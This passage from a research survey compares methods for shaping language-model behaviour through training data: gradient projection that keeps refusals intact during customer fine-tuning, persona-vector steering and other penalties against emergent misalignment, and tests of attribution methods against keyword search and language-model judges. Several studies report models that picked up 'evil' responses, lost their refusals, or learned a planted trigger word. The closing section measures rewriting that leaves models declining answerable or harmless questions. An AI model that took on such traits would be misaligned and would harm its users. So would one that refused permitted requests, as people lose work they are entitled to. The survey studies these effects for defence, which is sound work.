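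Suppose, for example, that $h$ contains one number for length and one for the added word. A long sentence is then $(1,1)$ if the added word is "Positive." and $(1,-1)$ if it is "Negative.". For a probe at $(1,1)$, the average similarity is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, so the penalty is 1. If training halves the second number, the similarity for group B rises to 0.6 and the penalty falls to 0.16. When the second number reaches zero, the penalty disappears and the classifier can no longer use the added word.

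In the second dataset, the task was to decide whether the main verb of a sentence ended in "-ing". Whether "the" or "a" came first also gave the answer in 99.7% of the 5,000 training sentences, but in only 66.7% of the test sentences. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs. Adversarial training here means training a second classifier to recover the irrelevant attribute from the model's representation, while training the model to prevent it.

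| Method | Sentence length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the added words | 85.0% | – |

Both versions beat adversarial training on both tasks. The abstract calls the advantage significant, but the reported significance tests compare each method only with ordinary fine-tuning. Embedding tuning did about as well as the full method, so penalising similarity between representations may be enough, at least on tasks this simple.

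### Forbidding updates that harm protected examples

A related approach protects chosen examples by forbidding any update that would raise the model's loss on them. It comes from research on continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) stored some examples from each earlier task and checked every update against them.

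Let $g$ be the gradient on the new data and $g_s$ the gradient on the protected examples. A training step against $g$ changes the protected loss by about $-\eta\,g\cdot g_s$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the dot product is negative, the step would raise the protected loss, and the method replaces $g$ with the closest gradient that would not. For a single protected set, this is

$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s.$$

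For example, suppose that the update gradient is $(2,-2)$ and the protected gradient is $(0,1)$. Their dot product is $-2$, so they conflict. With a step size of 0.1, the original update would raise the protected loss by about 0.2. The projection gives

$$(2,-2)-\frac{-2}{1}(0,1)=(2,0),$$

which leaves the protected loss unchanged to first order. This also slows learning. The original step would lower the loss on the new data by about 0.8 and the projected step lowers it by about 0.4.

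Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, and showed it each example once. With the constraint, its final accuracy across all the tasks was 86%, compared with 53% without it. Training on all the tasks shuffled together gave 83%. Learning later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones by an average of five percentage points, which the constraint allows because it prevents only increases in the protected loss.

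The original method needs a gradient for every earlier task at every step. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) replaces the per-task constraints with a single constraint on the average loss over stored examples. This is much faster, but it allows the loss on one task to rise if the loss on another falls enough to compensate.

The dot product in the test is the same quantity that TracIn adds up over training, so gradient projection uses a form of attribution. But it scores a whole batch at once, so it doesn't identify which examples cause the conflict. *GradShield* (2026) computes a similar dot product for each fine-tuning example, using the gradient of a safety score, and excludes the examples most likely to weaken safety. If the gradient $(2,-2)$ came from one such example, excluding it would discard both the harmful second part and the harmless first part, which projection keeps.

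### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face a similar forgetting problem. Even a few harmful examples in a customer's data can make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. One defence is to mix safety examples into the data, but this works badly when the data contain many harmful ones. The worked example shows why, since adding the protected gradient to the update with a weight of 1 gives $(2,-1)$, which still raises the protected loss. A larger weight would prevent this, but the developer would have to know in advance how strong the conflict will be.

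*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) projects the customer's gradient first and then adds the safety gradient. In the example this gives $(2,1)$, which lowers both losses. It computes the safety gradient from 100 harmful requests, using a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's.

They tested the method on 1,000 fine-tuning examples, with harmful examples mixed into a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to harmful requests for a four-billion-parameter model. The last column gives accuracy on the film reviews, averaged over five mixtures.

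| Method | 5% harmful data | 15% | 25% | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1 | 24.2 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| Adding a safety prompt after training | 3.7 | 13.6 | 19.7 | 93.4 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

SafeGrad's advantage has several sources. With 20% harmful data, mixing in safety examples left 32.7% of responses unsafe, compared with 11.7% for SafeGrad with an ordinary loss on refusals and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL loss, so the choice of loss matters as well as the projection. SafeGrad also gives the safety examples as much weight as the customer's data at every step, while mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 customer examples gives them about a tenth of the weight of the customer's data. Testing a version with the KL loss and equal weight but no projection would show what projection adds.

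Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, protect a model with a single example in which the assistant refuses to tell a user how to bypass safety checks. They treat the safety gradient for each block of parameters as a matrix and find the directions that account for most of it. About ten directions accounted for 85% to 90% of the safety gradient's squared length, but only 32% to 48% for the mathematics and code gradients. When the gradient from the customer's data conflicts with the safety gradient, their method removes the part of the update that lies in these directions.

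The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after five passes through two datasets, one of 100 harmful answers and the other of school mathematics.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Harmful data, ordinary | Harmful data, projected | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 24.0 | 29.4 | 1.8 |
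| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 12.4 | 14.5 | 0.3 |

Projection hardly affected what the models learned from the mathematics data. For Llama, accuracy was 84.7% with projection and 84.9% without. The models also became safer than they had been before fine-tuning. The method removes the parts of an update that would weaken refusal but keeps any parts that strengthen it, so harmless data may gradually push the model towards refusing. The success rate of harmful requests doesn't measure whether the model also refuses more harmless ones.

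Zhang and colleagues prove that projection slows learning only slightly if it removes few directions. However, the proof assumes that these directions are random and independent of the customer's gradient, whereas the method is needed only because they conflict with that gradient. The small loss of accuracy is better evidence that projection interferes little with learning.

They also prove a limit on how much the safety loss can rise. Projection cancels the first-order effect of a step but not the effect of curvature. In the worked example, if the curvature of the protected loss is at most 1, the projected step can still raise that loss by up to 0.02. These increases can add up over many steps, and the limit grows with how much the model learns from the new data.

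Zhang and colleagues found that gradients for harmless mathematics and code data mostly conflicted with the safety gradient. But Yi and colleagues found no conflict when all the data was harmless (an average cosine similarity of 0.02). Conflict appeared and grew as they added harmful examples. The difference in results may come from the tasks or models the two groups used.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the constraint to protect general abilities during safety training. It removes from each safety gradient the part that lies in directions important for general tasks. The paper reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than standard methods achieve with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and one followed by the other.

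### Steering the model during training

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, restrict training through the model's activations instead of its gradients. To build a vector for "evil", a developer has the model answer the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers.

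This direction can help flag training data, because answers whose activations lie far along it are likely to teach the model the trait. Xiao and Aranguri ranked preference pairs on a similar principle. Developers can also use the direction during training through preventative steering, in which they add a multiple of it to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

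Adding a vector that makes a model more evil during training can protect it, because the vector supplies some of the trait that the parameters would otherwise have to learn. Suppose the training answers require a trait level of 1 and the model starts at 0. Without steering, the parameters have to change enough to supply all of it. If the vector supplies 0.8, the parameters need to supply only 0.2, which is all that remains once the developer removes the vector.

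Flagging data with a persona vector is a form of activation-based attribution, but steering is not, because the vector comes from prompts the developer wrote and every training example gets the same treatment regardless of its effect.

### Penalties against broad misalignment

Rosser and Lee's experiment with risky financial advice showed how narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences against this effect that leave the harmful examples in the data:

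- A KL penalty on moving away from the original model's output probabilities.
- A penalty on moving away from the original model's activations.
- Preventative steering with an "evil" vector.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant and drops the instruction afterwards.
- Mixing in general chat examples equal to 5% of the data, chosen either at random or by a score.

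The score compares each chat example's loss under deliberately misaligned models with its loss under the original model. Examples with a larger gap score higher. The researchers also discarded refusals, because including them had made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model separately on four sets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. The table shows averages over the four. The first column gives the percentage of responses to general questions that were misaligned, and the second gives the percentage that were incoherent. The third gives the percentage of misaligned responses on the subject of the training data. If that figure is close to the one in the first row, the defence did not stop the model from learning its narrow task.

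| Defence | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Misaligned, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random chat examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected chat examples | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

Steering and the selected examples both nearly eliminated misalignment on general questions, but steering also reduced what the model learned about its narrow task. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

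The KL penalty and steering also interfered with some harmless training. Kaczér and colleagues devised an algebra task in which the usual operators swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached between 30% and 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 1% or less. The penalty discourages any large change in behaviour, whether harmful or useful. Steering did not affect the algebra task, and neither method reduced accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

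Steering failed with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but with steering, accuracy either did not improve or fell to 38%, depending on how strong the steering was. This is probably because the model has to learn from answers it produced while steered. Mixing in chat examples did not cause this problem.

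None of these defences uses attribution. The best of them scores candidate examples to add, not the harmful data, and it uses losses instead of estimated effects. The comparison therefore supports keeping harmful examples and counteracting them, but it gives no evidence that attribution-guided penalties would do this better than well-chosen additional data.

### What the developer must know in advance

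Influence tuning can only penalise reliance on an attribute that someone has identified and labelled. Anyone with those labels could also balance the groups or give exceptions more weight. Han and Tsvetkov compared their method with adversarial training but not with these simpler options. Jain and colleagues' removal method and Jung and colleagues' reweighting method do not need such labels for the training data.

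Han and Tsvetkov tried to reduce this burden by using attribute labels for only some of the training examples. With labels for 5%, influence tuning scored 78.2% on sentence length and 81.7% on verb form, slightly below adversarial training with all the labels. Embedding tuning scored slightly above adversarial training, at 78.8% and 84.9%. These averages leave out runs that failed to learn even the training data.

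It is also hard to see how the penalty could have produced the verb-form gain. Only about 15 of the 5,000 training sentences broke the misleading pattern, so a random 5% sample would contain fewer than one such sentence on average. Without any, the method cannot form two groups with the same label and different attributes.

Gradient projection needs less labelling, since a developer only has to supply some examples of the behaviour to protect. Yi and colleagues got nearly the same results with 20 safety examples as with 200, and Zhang and colleagues used just one. But the test for conflict only measures harm to those examples. If a customer's data made the model more sycophantic without affecting its refusals, a protected set of refusals would not reveal the change.

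A KL penalty on all the training data does not require the developer to name a behaviour, but it can also block useful learning. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares such a penalty with a narrower one for models that pick up a trait from another model's outputs. The narrow penalty applies only when the model drifts too far along a direction that represents the trait. In one test, it reduced misaligned responses to 6.5% with a fidelity score of 0.999. The KL penalty reduced them to 9.9% with a fidelity score of 0.911, and to 3.6% with a score of 0.876. The rates of 6.5% and 9.9% both varied by about five points between runs, so the narrow penalty's clearer advantage is in fidelity, but using it requires the developer to know which trait to look for.

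### Meeting the constraint without changing the behaviour

Influence is an estimate of what the model learns from an example, and training can lower a penalty on that estimate without changing the model's behaviour. In the embedding example, long sentences had the representations $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, depending on the added word. Suppose training adds a third number, equal to 10 for every sentence, which the classifier ignores. The similarity between $(1,1,10)$ and $(1,-1,10)$ is 0.98, so the penalty falls from 1 to 0.0004. The classifier can still use the added word as before, and its predictions do not change.

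The accuracy gains show that more than this happened in Han and Tsvetkov's experiments. But the effect of the penalty on influence was partly temporary. On the sentence-length task, the gap between the groups fell almost to zero in each round of influence tuning and grew again during the ordinary training that followed, so its final size depends partly on when training stops. It ended at 0.035, compared with 0.093 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.019 for a model trained without the added words.

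Steering can also change another behaviour more than the one it targets. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination (confident false statements) while steering with a hallucination vector. At the strongest setting, the models still scored between 70% and 95% for hallucination, but their compliance with harmful requests changed much more. On one benchmark, the success rate of such requests fell from 61% to 22% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 72% to 4% for Qwen2.5 7B.

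Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may have prevented the fine-tuning data from damaging refusals. After fine-tuning without steering, harmful requests to Llama succeeded 61% of the time with the hallucination data but only 8.2% with data that encouraged sycophancy. Steering against sycophancy worked better on its target, reducing the trait to 28%, but the success rate of harmful requests rose to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so that small rise could be noise, unlike the large falls with the hallucination vector.

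## Whether attribution picks better examples than cheaper methods

Most of the interventions described so far begin by choosing examples. A developer could choose them with an influence function, but could also search for keywords, ask a language model to read every example, take the examples with the highest training loss, or pick at random. If rewriting the answers to 1,600 random examples teaches a model to abstain as well as rewriting the answers to 1,600 influential ones does, the benefit comes from the new answers and attribution adds nothing.

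A fair test applies the same intervention to the same number of examples from each selection method, then retrains the model. Beating random choice isn't enough, because a method can do that and still do worse than a keyword search, which needs very little compute.

Many comparisons use a test that takes less compute, in which researchers plant examples known to cause a behaviour and check whether a selector ranks them near the top. This assumes the planted examples are the best ones to change, and that finding more of them leads to a better model. The second assumption did not hold for EK-FAC in Rosser and Lee's financial-advice experiment.

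### Nine selectors with the same rewriting

Luo and colleagues ran the fuller test on OLMo2-1B. They rewrote answers chosen from the same training data by nine selectors:

- EK-FAC influence.
- The absolute value of EK-FAC influence, which draws on both ends of the ranking.
- TRAK.
- The dot product of the example's gradient and the gradient for abstention.
- The cosine similarity of those two gradients.
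- The size of the example's gradient, whatever its direction.
- Training loss.
- The probe for unanswerable questions.
- Random choice.

The list covers several simpler explanations for why influence works. If gradient size or training loss worked as well, influence might only be selecting examples from which the model learns a lot. If the probe worked as well, influence might only be selecting prompts on the right topic.

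When the new answers taught the model to decline to answer, the two versions of influence came to have a larger effect than the other selectors as training went on, and most of the others stayed much closer to random choice. When the new answers encouraged the model to answer, the probe had the largest effect early on, but its effect faded and ordinary influence had a larger one by the end. The dot product uses the same two gradients as EK-FAC and leaves out only the curvature, so EK-FAC's larger effect suggests that correcting for curvature helps.

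This is the best evidence that attribution finds good examples to rewrite, but it covers one behaviour in one small model, and the results appear only as training curves. It also doesn't compare attribution with keyword search or a language-model judge. The probe could also have been a stronger baseline, since a developer could easily have skipped the top examples that already contained abstentions.

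The safety experiment on OLMo2-7B compared influence only with random selection, and its results were less favourable to influence. When Luo and colleagues replaced answers at the helpful end of the ranking with ones that agreed to comply, the average score on the same five safety tests fell from 80.5 to 45.5. Making the same change at the harmful end lowered the score to 54.9, the same as for random examples.

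Luo and colleagues also used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose examples for the three other models. The effects were sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than with each model's own ranking, but they were generally well above those from randomly chosen examples. A developer could therefore compute influence on a small model and use the ranking for a larger one. The result also suggests that the ranking reflects something about the examples themselves, which a person or a language model might recognise by reading them.

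### Four ways to rank preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri compared their activation ranking of the OLMo 2 preference pairs with two others. The first, an adaptation of LESS to DPO, compared each pair's gradient with gradients from the 150 prompts used to build the activation vector. The second used a language model to rate the toxicity of both answers, then ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, which was 7.63% with the original data.

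| Selector | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

All three rankings beat random choice for deletion at every size, but none was best throughout. The activation vector had the lowest rate in three columns, gradients in two and the judge in one. The activation vector did worse than random choice for switching 12,000 pairs.

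Xiao and Aranguri conclude that activation rankings work better for large interventions. They suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs less similar to the target behaviour. The conclusion about large interventions relies heavily on one result, the 5.78% for deleting 30,000 pairs chosen by gradient. Switching 30,000 pairs chosen by gradient worked well, and slightly better than switching 12,000.

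Small changes to a method also made a large difference. Xiao and Aranguri tried scoring each pair by its closest match among the 150 prompt vectors instead of by their average. Deleting 30,000 pairs by this score left 4.52% harmful responses, compared with 2.86% for the average. That difference is as large as many between unrelated methods, so the order of the three rankings is uncertain.

The judge is a strong baseline for this behaviour because anyone who reads a pair can see that one answer complies with a harmful request. However, the activation ranking cost less than a tenth as much as the judge or the other alternative.

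### Removing whole sources

Deleting pairs in groups instead of individually reduced harmful responses the most. For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri found the four source models with the largest share of their accepted answers in the top 3,000 pairs. They then deleted every pair that contained an answer from any of those models.

| Ranking used to find the sources | Accepted answers from the four sources | Harmful responses | Mathematics score |
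|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 7.63% | 72.5% |
| Activation vector (average) | 99,004 | 2.33% | 72.1% |
| Activation vectors (closest match) | 92,622 | 1.17% | 74.2% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 49,159 | 3.28% | 70.3% |
| Language-model judge | 32,099 | 3.03% | 72.9% |

The best result, an 85% reduction, came from deleting four sources, compared with 78% for switching 30,000 pairs. Those sources had written only 1,130 (about 38%) of the accepted answers in the top 3,000 pairs, so deleting them must have left many of the highest-ranked pairs in the data.

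A possible explanation is that a ranking can identify a bad source even when it misses most of that source's bad pairs. Suppose a source wrote 20,000 accepted answers, 1,000 of them harmful, and the ranking finds 400 of the harmful ones. Deleting those 400 leaves 600 harmful answers, while deleting everything from the source removes all 1,000 along with 19,000 good answers. Choosing groups therefore requires less accuracy from the ranking, because errors on single pairs tend to average out, but it only works if someone can divide the data into meaningful groups and do without the ones deleted.

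The experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that deleting more data has a larger effect. The two activation methods removed at least three times as many pairs as any deletion by rank, and no control removed four random sources. The judge and the average activation vector also picked entirely different sources, yet removing either set reduced harmful responses to about 3% or less. But mathematics scores stayed close to 72.5%, well above the model's 53.8% before DPO, so the deletions did not simply undo the training.

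If sources are the right unit, attribution may be unnecessary. A developer could read a few hundred answers from each source, or have a language model do so, and estimate how often that source's answers comply with harmful requests.

### Matching words instead of meaning

BM25, the standard version of keyword search, has matched or beaten influence functions at finding the training text that a fact comes from. It scores a document by the words it shares with a query, giving rare words more weight, and doesn't use any information about the model.

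Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, blame the way researchers usually set up influence functions. If $f$ is the loss on one test answer, the most influential training examples tend to share words with that answer. Their method instead uses

$$f(\theta)=v^\top a(x,\theta),$$

where $a(x,\theta)$ is the model's internal activation for a prompt $x$ and $v$ is a direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". The rest of the influence function stays the same.

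Kowal and colleagues also show how this leads to a much cheaper score. They drop the curvature, then assume that a training example moves the activations for the test prompt in the same way as it moves its own. Finally, they replace the remaining gradient with a difference in activations, which gives

$$v^\top\big(a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big),$$

where $y$ is the training answer and $y'$ is the answer the model would have written itself. Developers already use this score to flag data with persona vectors, and Xiao and Aranguri's method resembles it. The derivation helps to explain why such methods can work, but the second and third steps are rough approximations, so it does not guarantee that they will.

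Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets covering misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed the most or least influential ones, retrained a seven-billion-parameter model and had a language model rate how evil its responses were. They report that Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets, and that the scores that needed less computation often matched ordinary influence functions. In the abstract, they make the weaker claim that the new methods perform comparably to influence functions. All four selectors were attribution methods, so the test does not show whether a judge would have done better.

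One result suggests that attribution could add information to a judge's labels. Training on all the insecure-code data gave an evil score of about 1%, while training on a small influential subset gave about 10%. Some of the insecure examples therefore did far more harm than others, and labels that only separate secure from insecure code would not show this difference.

On a dataset of real conversations, the simplest score, which uses only $v^\top a(x,y)$ without subtracting the model's own answer, did best. Training on the 5% of examples with the safest scores produced a model that followed instructions about as well as one trained on the full dataset and had a lower evil score. However, Kowal and colleagues found that the scores that need less compute worked less well when the fine-tuning data was very different from the test prompts.

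### When keyword search is enough

*Under the Influence* (2026) tests how well influence functions and BM25 find training sentences that contain a particular grammatical feature. For sentences like "there is a problem", influence functions found up to 86% of the relevant examples and beat BM25. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", they found 30% of the relevant examples, while BM25 found all of them. Reflexive pronouns are a short list of distinctive words, which probably explains the difference.

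In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the useful sentences do not contain the grammatical feature being tested. They trained five small language models, each with about 67 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. For each of 15 features, they set aside the sentences that matched a rule for the feature, then used EK-FAC to select the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They removed the selected sentences and retrained from scratch with the same starting parameters and data order.

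For every feature and every model, removing the sentences selected by attribution lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest also lowered accuracy less than removing those selected by attribution. Removing the sentences selected for one feature lowered accuracy on that feature by a median of 11.4 points, but on other features by only 0.3.

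This is strong evidence that influence can find useful text that keyword search misses. It comes from removing training data, which had weak effects in fine-tuning, and it may not carry over to larger models or to behaviours such as abstention. Dai and colleagues also found that the influential sentences met some of the structural conditions for each feature far more often than random sentences did. A selector that looked for partly matching grammar might therefore have found many of them without attribution.

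### Repetition and distractors

Attribution can also fail because of how researchers compute the scores. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter model made-up facts, such as the value that an invented function always returns. Only the documents stating a fact could have taught it, so the researchers knew which documents a selector should pick. They then asked about each fact in wording that none of its documents had used, and counted how many of its $N$ documents were among the $N$ ranked highest.

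With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK found under 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, which were documents worded like the test question but about a different function. The distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. BM25 did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name to search for.

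Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, though only a few of them state the fact. The second is that the usual loss gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

A token predicted with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, even if it is the token that states the fact. This is the same low-loss penalty, applied to single tokens. Using only the gradient on the right, without the factor $1-p$, removes this penalty.

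In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus distractors, a simple dot product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Scoring each document by its top ten tokens alone raised this to 30%, changing the loss alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the two changes together raised the average score by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on an existing benchmark of real facts, removing the highest-ranked documents and measuring how much factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means a better selection method. When the most documents were removed, changing the loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

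Some of the disappointing results for attribution may therefore be due to poor scoring. Luo and colleagues used the ordinary loss for their rewriting experiments, so they might find even better examples with an improved score. But the improvement may be smaller for behaviours than for facts, since a behaviour such as flattery may depend on the whole answer rather than a few tokens.

### Reinforcement learning

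*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) uses a tool called BehaviorTrace to test attribution in reinforcement learning, where the training examples are the model's own answers. Early in training, Nautiyal gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model bonus rewards for answers that contained a nonsense word, to teach it to produce the word in response to a trigger. In a closely matched earlier set-up, removing the rewarded answers and retraining made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing random answers had no effect. The behaviour therefore had a cause in the training data for attribution to find.

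In the first test, each method had to find the rewarded answers using one gradient per training step. The table shows the share of each method's selections that were correct in three training runs.

| Selector | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style score | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
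| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The fourth row weakens an otherwise good case for attribution. Gradient size is measured without reference to the behaviour, yet it did best in two of the three runs. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing if they all earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ, so it also produced larger gradients.

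Nautiyal then generated new answers and computed a separate gradient for each one. A score of 0.5 is chance level. In the third run, gradient similarity scored 0.669, but the probability the model assigned to each answer scored 0.724. After he corrected for this probability, gradient similarity scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs. The 0.624 fell to 0.526 with a new sample of answers from the second model, so two samples from the same model could lead to opposite conclusions.

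In all three runs, the gradient for the nonsense word itself pointed in the expected direction, but the gradient for the whole answer did not do so reliably. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that averaging over a document hides the important tokens. The experiment is a poor test of attribution's practical value, because a text search for the nonsense word would find nearly all the rewarded answers. It mainly shows that selector comparisons need repeated runs and a control for gradient size, which Luo and colleagues included.

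### Explanation instead of selection

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinctive value of attribution for pretraining is that it can help explain why some documents are useful. A ranking of documents helps only with the training run it was computed for. But if developers can learn from the ranking why certain documents help, they can turn the reason into a simple rule and apply it to new data without computing influence again.

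Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they discuss a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues that used EK-FAC to make a model less toxic. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues found that common words and isolated unusual tokens had distorted the document scores. After correcting for this, they penalised the model for learning roughly 2% of the tokens, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Matlin and colleagues point out that the study leaves open whether a classifier of toxic tokens, which would take less compute, would have worked as well.

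Matlin and colleagues propose a test that would prove them wrong if rules derived from attribution did not beat other rules for choosing data. Researchers would use attribution to derive a rule, then compare it on a new corpus with rules based on classifiers or on how well a model predicts each document. Every method would get the same total computation, including what it took to discover the rule. If attribution used a thousand hours of computing time, researchers could spend that time on more training for the other methods.

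The synthetic text for induction heads is close to what they have in mind, since it was built from patterns in a small model's influential documents and used to train larger models.

### What would settle the question

No experiment has yet compared all the serious selection methods by rewriting the examples they choose. For each behaviour, researchers would rewrite the same number of examples chosen by EK-FAC, EK-FAC with the corrected loss, an activation score, BM25, a language-model judge and random selection. The judge should be given a description of the new answers so that it can skip examples that already teach the behaviour. Each condition needs several training runs because the method that appears best currently leads by only one or two percentage points.

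The choice of which behaviour to test matters most. Abstention and refusal are easy to recognise in text, which favours judges and keyword search. Attribution can help more when the harmful training examples do not resemble the behaviour they cause, as when insecure code makes a model express evil views. Sycophancy would be another useful test, since its causes may be spread across many ordinary-looking conversations. If a judge matched attribution on abstention but did worse on evil views and sycophancy, developers would know when attribution is worth using.

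The evidence also comes from relatively small models. The comparison of nine selectors used a model with one billion parameters, the grammar experiments used one with 67 million, and the preference rankings used one with seven billion. Researchers have computed influence for a model with 52 billion parameters, but none of these comparisons retrained a model of that size. Rankings from small models might make such a test practical, because only the retraining would need the large model.

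For preference data, the most useful additional control would be to remove all pairs from four randomly chosen source models with a similar number of pairs. This would show how much of the 85% reduction depends on which sources are removed. Another experiment could switch the preferences in pairs from the worst sources, but only where a judge agrees that the rejected answer is better. This would test whether a developer can get the same benefit without discarding so much data.

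## Side effects, costs and durability

Rewriting and switching can change a model's behaviour more than deletion does, but they can also do more damage to behaviour the developer wanted to keep.

### What rewriting damages

In the abstention experiments, rewriting taught models to decline unanswerable questions, but also some answerable ones. Precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were correct, measures this side effect.

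| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful end rewritten | Harmful end rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.663 | 0.663 | 0.631 | 0.617 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.746 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.638 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.725 | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.717 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.770 | 0.727 | 0.707 | 0.677 |

This penalty, which Luo and colleagues call minor, looks larger as a count of questions. Their figures imply that for every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, the original OLMo2-7B correctly abstained on about 47 and wrongly declined about 14 answerable ones. After they rewrote the examples ranked most harmful, those numbers rose to about 63 and 30. The model therefore gained roughly one wrong abstention for every right one, and its overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Rewriting random examples gave a worse ratio, adding about three right abstentions and five wrong ones. Whether the trade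 is acceptable depends on how much worse an invented answer is than an unnecessary refusal.

As intended, the extra abstentions came mainly on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two types Luo and colleagues had used to compute influence. On questions that left out necessary context, rewriting influential examples often had less effect than rewriting random ones.

Rewriting also slightly reduced mathematical ability. OLMo2-1B's score on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to 36.2% after rewriting either end of the ranking, and to 35.5% after rewriting random examples. The loss therefore seems to come from replacing 1,600 ordinary answers with stock replies, regardless of which answers are replaced. The paper does not include the same test on models trained after deletion, which would show how much of the loss comes from the missing answers and how much from the stock replies.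 Scores on common sense and science questions changed little.

The side effects were larger in the safety experiment. XSTest is a benchmark for exaggerated refusal, and higher scores are better here. OLMo2-7B's score fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when the examples at the helpful end were rewritten with refusals as the new answers. Rewriting the harmful end lowered the score to 0.368, while rewriting random examples left it at 0.504. Deleting random examples raised it to 0.600, so the score varies a good deal by chance, but not enough to explain the fall of 0.264 after the refusal rewrite.

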